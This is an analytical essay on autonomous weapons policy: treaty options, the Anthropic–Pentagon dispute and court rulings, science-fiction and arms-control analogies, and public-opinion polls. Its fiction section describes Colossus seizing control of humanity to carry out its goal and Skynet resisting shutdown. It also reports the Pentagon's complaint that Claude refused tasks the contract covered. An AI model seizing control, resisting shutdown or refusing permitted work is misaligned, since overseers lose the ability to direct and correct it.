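The United States argues against binding rules, according to the Lieber Institute. It says that existing law is enough, that fixed standards would weaken armies whose enemies have no such limits, and that commanders, operators and the officials who approve weapons remain responsible in any case.

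Existing law requires human judgment, but that does not guarantee compliance. The Lieber article, which is mostly sympathetic to the American position, cites reports about Israel's Lavender program as a sign that flexible judgment can become a formality when software produces targets faster than people can examine them. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because people approved its recommendations.

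The most serious argument against limits is that they could weaken the armies that follow them. If one side's drones keep working under jamming and the other side's turn back, the more careful army may lose the battle. But this is mainly an argument against requiring a person to approve every attack. A treaty that allowed autonomous attacks on tanks but banned them on people would give up much less military advantage.

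Any treaty would be hard to enforce, because the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software, and armies won't let foreign inspectors read their code. Investigators may sometimes recover the code anyway, as they reportedly did from a drone in Zaporizhzhia. If a treaty banned targeting people, they could check whether the software was designed to do so, but they could hardly use it to tell whether someone had exercised "context-appropriate judgment." Encryption would make the code much harder to examine.

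States can agree on measures short of a treaty. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, describes governments that would accept a political declaration or guidance on existing law as a first step, and others that fear a modest agreement would use up the chance for a better one. That fear is reasonable, because states that dislike binding rules could cite a weak declaration as proof that the problem is solved. But a declaration that named specific limits would at least give outsiders a standard to hold armies to, and the new mandate allows for such a declaration.

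A narrow treaty against autonomous weapons that target people seems worth having even if the largest powers don't join at first. It would do little about Russia's drones, but it would stop its members from gradually adopting the same practice through repeated exceptions.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how armies use their software. Anthropic's model Claude was already in classified American systems when the company's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in the winter of 2025–26. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

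Hegseth asked Anthropic in February to drop the limits, and it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In March the government formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and forbid its contractors to use it in defence work.

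The government relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two cases:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the government used | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
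| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Main ground | The government was punishing the company for its speech | The restrictions in Claude posed a security risk |

The rulings conflict less than they seem. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in San Francisco, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract covered.

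The evidence for that fear was mixed. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that under the law, a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly does not pose this kind of risk.

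Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court also reverses this ruling, the Washington designation stands, though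 it does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits would be far broader than the two exceptions the company has named publicly. His description is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's use of Claude to support operations in the war against Iran after the talks had collapsed. But the terms may have differed between contracts, and a customer who needs a task done can see a refusal as broader than the supplier does.

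Michael argues more broadly that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, so software they can't use for weapons puts that supply chain at risk. The Pentagon does need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic was open about its restrictions, so the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without banning contractors from using Claude. The courts are still deciding whether the ban is legal.

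Even if Anthropic had won its exception for autonomous weapons, the exception would not have applied to most current targeting software. In Maven, Claude reportedly suggested targets for people to approve, which makes it a decision-support system. The exception would not have required anyone to check those suggestions carefully.

The June White House memorandum that ordered the new directive also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that repeatedly acts against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. OpenAI had already reached an agreement with the Pentagon that, the Lieber Institute reports, refers to the existing policy requirements for human control. If the agreement follows that policy as it changes, a new version of Directive 3000.09 could loosen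 OpenAI's limits without negotiation with the company.

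## Which stories and historical comparisons frame the debate?

In *The Feeling of Power*, Asimov (1958) imagined a future Earth whose people have relied on computers for so long that nobody can multiply without one. Earth is at war with the planet Deneb. Each side's computers block the other's missiles, and after five years the war is at a stalemate. Then Myron Aub, a low-grade technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby, copies their methods and works out 17 × 23 on paper. A general dismisses this until his own computer confirms a much longer calculation.

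The government starts a secret project to develop the skill, and the general, Weider, takes charge. He tells his scientists that a warship without a computer would take a fifth of the time to build and cost a tenth as much. He also hopes for missiles that carry a man or two to do the calculations. These would be lighter and more intelligent than computer-guided missiles, and he could launch them in large numbers because "A man is much more dispensable than a computer." Aub, who has been listening, goes back to his room and kills himself.

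Weider wants to put humans back into decisions about killing, whereas people usually worry that machines will push them out. His reason is that machines in his world are expensive and soldiers are more expendable. A manned missile would satisfy a rule that a person must control every attack, because a human would be in the loop until it hit, but few people would call it humane.

The price comparison has since reversed. The computers that investigators found in Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each, far less than training a pilot. Weider's reasoning still applies, but an army that risks whatever is cheapest to lose will now risk the drone rather than a pilot.

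The story also reverses the usual argument about reliability, with a character doubting people rather than computers. Loesser, who controls a large computer business, objects that the human mind is "capricious", whereas a computer gives the same answer to the same problem each time. The programmer Shuman replies that people and machines perform the same operations on the same facts. He is right about multiplication, as anyone with a pocket computer can check. But Weider then assumes that people who can multiply will also be good at steering missiles past changing defences, and nobody in the story tests that.

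### Orders that nobody can recall

In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel that Sidney Lumet filmed two years later, an equipment fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow. The crews are under orders to ignore later voice messages, since an enemy could fake them, so even the president cannot call them back. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general sends the order, and a damaged radio keeps one crew from hearing the recall. Their bomb triggers a Soviet doomsday machine.

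Real American bombers on alert flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a valid order to continue, so a broken radio would normally have sent a crew home. In both stories, this safeguard fails because a false order reaches the crews first. A ballistic missile has no such turning point, so the stories are a better warning about missiles than about the bombers they portray. They also apply to a drone when an enemy has jammed its radio link, because nobody can call it back.

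The doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* is fully automatic, but the best evidence suggests that the Soviet Perimeter system never was. The film's joke is that such a machine is pointless if the enemy doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union never advertised Perimeter either, but its secrecy made more sense because one purpose of the system was to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before launching.

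### Colossus and Skynet

In D.F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus links with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to fire unless people obey. In *The Terminator* (1984), people try to unplug Skynet, a defence computer that has become self-aware. It starts a nuclear war and then sends robots to kill the survivors.

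These stories depend on three conditions: people give a machine control of the weapons, they lose the ability to switch it off, and its aims conflict with theirs. No state is known to have given a computer authority to launch nuclear missiles. Some weapons already fire without a person's approval, but a Harpy drone does nothing beyond finding and attacking a radar. TechSpot's *The Terminator at 40* points out that today's armed robots "don't hate us as Skynet does" and aren't superintelligent.

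Real military AI is also much less conspicuous. In *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, Intagliata quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who was worried about "much simpler technologies" than the Terminator. As examples of what armies had deployed by 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* lists uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, and software that helps coordinate battles.

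*Colossus* is the more useful of the two stories because its computer turns on people without hating them. Its makers told it to prevent war, and it concludes that ruling humanity is the surest way. A future system with wide powers could plausibly also pursue its assigned goal in a way its makers never wanted. With current targeting software, a more likely danger is that busy staff will approve whatever it recommends.

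### Slaughterbots

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017. In the film, a company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Throughout the film, the drones work exactly as their owners intend.

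Responsible Statecraft (2022) describes a similar weapon, a group of drones that fit in one shipping container and hunt people by a "signature" such as carrying a weapon or having a particular skin colour. The article adds that the technology already exists, which is true of the parts. Small explosive drones, cheap cameras and recognition software are on sale, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently combined them. But a drone that fits in a hand can fly for only a few minutes, and recognising a moving face from the air is harder than matching two passport photographs.

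The film's perfect accuracy is its least realistic part. If a swarm carried photographs of 100 people and compared them with every face in a city of a million, it would make 100 million comparisons. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a million, it would pick out about 100 people who weren't on the list.

An army that obeys the law would have to care about those 100 people, but the killers in the film would not. Better testing wouldn't stop them, and neither would a rule requiring human control, since they control their drones very well. A treaty could still help by discouraging armies from making so many of these drones that some reach the black market. Its effect would depend on whether killers could easily build their own from commercial parts.

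### How *WarGames* reached the White House

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the air-defence command, and starts a simulated nuclear war. Officers see the simulation on their screens and mistake it for a Soviet attack. The computer has replaced missile crews because some hesitated to launch in a test. It then tries to fire the missiles itself.

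The false attack in the film was realistic, since a test scenario had appeared on NORAD's live displays in November 1979. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film, argues that the film presents a new relationship between people and their screens and isn't mainly about telling games from reality. This reading fits NORAD, where officers see an attack on a screen whether it is real or simulated.

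The break-in was realistic too. Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* that the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard about programs that dialled every number in an area code to find other computers. They doubted that a military computer could be reached over a public telephone line, so they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had helped design NORAD's software. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open because they liked to work from home at weekends.

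The Reagan Library lists the film among those shown to President Reagan at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later, at a meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Kaplan reports that Vessey came back a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think."

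On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, a directive on protecting government computers and communications. It warned that foreign states were already exploiting such systems. It made the defence secretary responsible for protecting them and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the directive one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

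Government papers support a more modest version of that claim. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft with an official's note attached. According to the note, a White House staffer had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, 82 days after Reagan's question. The NSA's draft extended the policy to computers, which the official thought significantly changed its scope.

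The timing fits Kaplan's account, and so does the choice of chair for the main committee. Vessey had passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence. The 1983 draft didn't specify a chair, but the final directive gave the job to the holder of Latham's post.

However, neither the draft nor the directive mentions the film, and officials had other reasons to act. The government was buying computers quickly, and its rules dated from 1977. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also urged revised information security guidance in October 1983, though the group was already at work by then. The film probably made the matter more urgent for a president who might otherwise have ignored it, but officials would likely have made some revisions anyway.

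Ware had warned about networked computers in a 1967 paper, which annoyed the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Sixteen years later, the film brought much the same warning to the president. But the resulting policy covered only break-ins and interception, not the film's larger subject, which is whether a computer should replace the people who launch missiles. Even the film's effect on computer security soon faded, because members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency authority over American computers.

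### *The Terminator* in American policy

*The Terminator* has lasted longer in politics, though it is harder to connect to any decision. Delegates from 87 countries spoke at the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and a photograph in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) shows science-fiction imagery there. In New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, the American official Christopher Ford complained that "endless Terminator tropes" hampered policy debates.

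American defence officials have used the tropes too. Reynolds (2023) recalls that General Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the difficulty of knowing what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how America should respond if its competitors' Terminators could decide faster, "even if they're bad". A congressman in Asimov's story makes a similar case for teaching people arithmetic before Deneb does. In both cases, fear of the enemy's progress becomes a reason to go ahead with a new method before anyone knows whether it works.

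The political scientists Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode compared the United States' written submissions to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022 with the stories in the first two *Terminator* films. They found hopeful stories about "machine guardians", which protect people from harm, carry out human commands and use force with superhuman accuracy. The second film has such a guardian, a reprogrammed Terminator that protects a boy. They argue that the films can support arguments for these weapons as well as against them.

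This evidence supports a resemblance but does little to show that the films influenced anyone. A diplomat who had never seen them could claim that accurate weapons protect people, because armies have long said this about guided bombs. *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) had already objected to blaming science fiction for opposition to autonomous weapons, arguing that American stories also contain many benign killer robots.

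The films may do more harm by directing attention to the wrong machines. Bode and Huelss (2017) argue that the image of humanoid monsters makes people focus on sophisticated future weapons and wait to see if they arrive. Meanwhile, armies can change what counts as acceptable by using simpler weapons. When a Ukrainian drone maker described a "Terminator" mode in 2026, he meant small quadcopters with recognition software, which people waiting for a walking robot could have missed.

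### Gunpowder and the atomic bomb

Campaigners and officials also use historical comparisons. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Gunpowder is a good comparison for the pace of change. Guns took centuries to displace older weapons, and automation has also advanced in stages since armies began using machines to calculate aim. But gunpowder is an odd model for anyone who wants a ban, because no agreement kept it out of war, and people could equally use it to argue that resistance is useless.

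The nuclear comparison conveys how serious the danger might be, but exaggerates what one weapon can do. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people, and it would take that many successful strikes to match it with drones that each killed one person. Nuclear arms are also much easier to control because they need scarce materials that inspectors can count, whereas anyone with a copy of targeting software can make another. The 2015 letter acknowledged this difference and treated it as grounds for more alarm, since cheap weapons would spread.

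In April 2024 Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told a conference in Vienna that this was his generation's "Oppenheimer moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The comparison is a useful reminder that the people who build a weapon share responsibility for it and may regret their work.

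The phrase is misleading about timing, however. The nuclear age has a clear starting date, the first test in July 1945. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent date, and Harpy has been in service since the early 1990s. The phrase may also overstate scientists' influence. The United States built the hydrogen bomb despite Oppenheimer's objections and later withdrew his security clearance. Similarly, in Asimov's story, Shuman reflects at Aub's funeral that the work will continue without him.

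### Landmines, lasers and submarines

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, included veterans of the campaign against landmines, such as the Nobel laureate Jody Williams. The most important similarity between a mine and an autonomous weapon is that the user doesn't choose the victim. The mine campaign also offers a precedent for getting around deadlocked talks. In 1996, talks under the CCW, the convention that now hosts the discussions on autonomous weapons, produced only restrictions on mines. Canada and other governments then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW, which they finished in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Bode and colleagues (2023) argue that rules for autonomous weapons likewise depend on some group of states or other actors leading a process outside the CCW.

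But mines were much easier to ban. By the 1990s they had maimed civilians for decades, so campaigners could point to thousands of amputees, while the known victims of AI-guided autonomous weapons are few and disputed. An army can also prove that it has destroyed a stockpile of mines, whereas if it deletes the software that lets a drone choose its targets, it can reinstall a copy the next day. Even the mine ban is less secure than it was, since Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

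The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can forbid a weapon before armies use it widely. States adopted it by consensus in 1995, under the CCW itself. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Its narrow scope makes it a good model for a similarly narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang also draws on earlier arms-control agreements and recommends targeted prohibitions over waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

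Armies gave up little when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers, though, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. For the same reason, it is hard to credit the ban for how rare these weapons have been since. Autonomy is far more valuable to armies, because it keeps a drone useful when an enemy jams its radio. A ban on autonomous weapons would also come after some had already been used.

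Submarines are a less encouraging precedent. Between the world wars, the major naval powers agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To obey, a submarine had to surface, which made it easy to hit. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction. Bode and Huelss mention unrestricted submarine warfare as a case in which practice undermined an agreed norm. A rule that every drone must wait for a person's approval could fail in the same way under heavy jamming, which is another reason to prefer banning only autonomous attacks on people.

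## What does the public think, and do stories change it?

Most people say that a human should decide whether a weapon kills. Yet many of them accept a particular autonomous weapon if pollsters describe it as defensive, more accurate than the alternative, or necessary against an enemy. Reminders of science fiction seem to affect the answers of keen fans but not of most other people, though researchers have done only limited testing of this.

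### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, so most people probably answered before the war with Iran began on 28 February.

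Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The first three uses in the table don't directly involve killing and the last three do. Within each group of three, the software's role increases.

| Use of AI | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
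| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The last use had the lowest average rating in all nine countries, from 3.89 in Britain to 5.06 in Taiwan. People were much less troubled by software that identifies targets for air strikes, although a program like Maven can influence who is killed without firing a weapon.

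Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people don't oppose military AI in general, partly because every average rating was above 3.5, which they give as the midpoint of the scale. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4. Only one of the 54 averages falls below that, Britain's 3.89 for the autonomous weapon, and elsewhere they correctly describe it as below the midpoint. An average slightly above 4 also doesn't mean that most people approve. American ratings of the autonomous weapon averaged 4.31 with a standard deviation of nearly two points, so there were probably large groups for and against.

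The averages also leave out people who answered "cannot assess", a share that ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the averages may overstate support. In France, 674 people gave the autonomous weapon an average rating of 4.42. If the other 326 had rated it about 3.1 on average, the French average would fall to 4.

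Participants also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. In Spain, agreement averaged 6.09 out of 7, but the autonomous weapon still scored 4.87. Many Spanish participants evidently accepted the weapon despite agreeing with the principle.

The weapon's description may explain much of this. Participants read about a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield". That wording leaves out civilians, and "units" could suggest vehicles as easily as people. A drone searching a town for fighters would probably have scored lower.

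### What supporters have in common

Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one score for support for military AI, then used a regression to estimate how that score changes with one view while the others stay the same. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher scored 0.45 points higher on support. A one-point increase in willingness to accept military force went with an increase of 0.17. Support barely changed with moral opposition to lethal autonomy, falling 0.01 points for each one-point increase.

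That last result is less surprising given that five of the six uses don't involve a weapon that kills by itself. Someone who thinks such weapons are immoral has no reason to oppose software that recommends evacuation routes. When the researchers analyzed the autonomous lethal weapon separately, people who were one standard deviation more opposed on principle rated it about 0.17 points lower (β = −0.17), but people who were one standard deviation more positive about AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher.

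These figures don't show that liking AI makes people support military AI. Trust in government could raise both scores, because one of the questions about benefits was whether AI would help governments plan and manage crises.

People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use (b = 0.10), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that some people may want their own army to have a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it too. A simpler possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost everything, which would make answers to unrelated questions correlate.

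Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the rest was among people in the same country. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where experience of war might make a larger difference.

### Why campaigners' polls find more opposition

Ipsos also ran several international polls for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. About 61 percent of respondents opposed "killer robots", according to *Algorithmic Aversion*, an article on American attitudes to these weapons. The article points out that such polls often give no context, and that some of the opposition may come from pacifists, who oppose all killing in war.

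The polls matter to campaigners partly for legal reasons. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that widespread opposition is evidence that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret it, and a poll is weaker evidence of public conscience if the answers change easily.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the campaigners' claim in an American survey and found about 55 percent opposed to fully autonomous weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the military were more opposed than the general public. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, but a national survey includes very few of them because only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty.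 The results at least count against the idea that only people who know little about war dislike these weapons.

### Changing the question

In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz adapted Carpenter's question and added reasons why an army might need autonomous weapons. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, as he explains in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

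*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, gives figures that appear to come from this experiment. Support was 61 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they were for offensive use and worked no better. Because the weapons' purpose and effectiveness both changed, we can't tell from these two figures how much each contributed to the 20-point difference.

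Public opinion also seems to depend on what the enemy does. In *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz says that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons. That may be too strong, since people could still think the weapons immoral but decide that losing to an enemy who has them would be worse.

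Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had prompted people to think about the weapons' usefulness but left out moral concerns. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the public's considered view, since people in a real debate would hear both sides. But Horowitz's results still show that many people who oppose the weapons in general will accept them for a particular purpose.

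Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, try to explain why some people's views change more easily than others'. They classify attitudes by whether people hold them as moral convictions, and by whether people care about what the weapon *is* or what it *does*. For example, a more accurate weapon might persuade an opponent who thinks these machines will kill too many civilians, but not one who thinks a machine must never choose to kill. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, opponents had varied reasons, and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

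*Algorithmic Aversion* tested the importance of accuracy more directly. Each of its 999 American participants received one of five versions of a story about a UN-authorised military operation against insurgents. A commander could send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one, and participants said which they preferred. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify a target and in whether the story made officers responsible for civilian deaths.

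People tended to prefer the piloted drone when they had no information favouring the autonomous one. Many more chose the autonomous drone when it had even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying a target. Telling participants that officers would answer for mistakes had no clear effect, although 53 percent of opponents in a 2020 Ipsos poll had said that such weapons would be unaccountable. The researchers also found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. These participants apparently cared more about who would be killed by mistake than about accountability or dignity, which underlie two of the objections philosophers have discussed most.

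Accuracy matters to people outside the United States too. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises a similar experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were the most supportive of autonomous weapons, but people may answer questions about military policy less freely in China.

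A 2024 survey in Japan, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Participants gave more weight to avoiding civilian casualties than to avoiding military ones.

Participants in these experiments could take the stated risks as facts, but voters can't, because armies rarely publish error rates. An army that wanted public support could therefore claim that its autonomous weapons were more accurate.

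### Polls around the war with Iran

The company Morning Consult polled Americans about these weapons twice, once shortly before the war began and once shortly after. The technology-policy think tank ITIF commissioned the first poll, of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. While 21 percent wanted America to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent chose to research them without deploying them, and 13 percent opposed even research.

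The second poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. The group favours stronger safeguards on AI, as shown in Rocco's announcement of the results, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. Three-quarters of respondents agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI.

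That wording makes it easy to agree, since hardly anyone proposes leaving such decisions *entirely* to AI, and the Pentagon's own policy requires human judgment. When the pollsters asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life, 57 percent said no and 29 percent said yes. That is still a clear majority against, but smaller than the headline suggests. Having to answer a yes-or-no question with "agree" or "disagree" may have confused some people.

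In the same poll, 73 percent said military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system kills. An ITIF poll before the war found 79 percent support, but it used different wording, so comparing the two polls can't show whether the war changed anyone's mind.

ITIF's poll also covered the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Respondents thought, by 53 to 29 percent, that companies should be allowed to set such limits rather than give the military full access. Among those who had heard of the dispute, half said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, and 35 percent said it was necessary for national security. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a poll of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, nearly half sided with Anthropic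 rather than Defence Secretary Hegseth.

These opinions may not be firm. In the ITIF poll, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do about a company that refuses these uses, 41 percent wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, but 31 percent were unsure.

In the same poll, 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. But 35 percent of Republicans wanted America to develop and deploy the weapons, compared with 16 percent of Democrats. And 58 percent of Democrats thought companies should be free to restrict how their AI is used, compared with 43 percent of Republicans. A politician could therefore support human control without losing many voters from either party, but would find it harder to defend a company that tries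 to impose it.

### Do killer-robot films cause the opposition?

Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes blame the public's fears on films like *The Terminator* and on campaigners who use the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this explanation in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarise for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the questions about films first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

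Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect across the whole sample. Carpenter had found earlier that the label made no difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans "strong", but they don't give its size in their summary.

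Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, so their experiment gives some evidence that reminding science fiction fans of films can change their answers. It doesn't show that watching the films made them oppose the weapons. People choose whether to watch science fiction, and those who watch it for years may differ from others in age, politics or interest in technology.

The result for fans could also be a fluke, because there were probably few of them. If a tenth of the sample were fans, Young and Carpenter would have compared about 50 who answered the film questions first with about 50 who answered them later. Opposition in two groups that small could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance.

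The lack of an effect on everyone else is stronger evidence, but with 500 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a change of two or three points. It also tested only a short reminder. Most Americans already know what a Terminator is, including many who have never seen the films, so a few survey questions may add little to an impression they formed long ago.

When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They raised moral and practical worries instead. Young and Carpenter conclude that fear of the weapons themselves explains more of the opposition than campaigners' language does. People don't always know where their fears come from, but the other experiments support this conclusion, because information about mistakes changed many people's answers and the phrase "killer robots" did not.

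Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Researchers could better test fiction's influence by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated film, then asking both groups about autonomous weapons several weeks later. Even that would measure only the effect of one film on adults who had grown up with many similar films.
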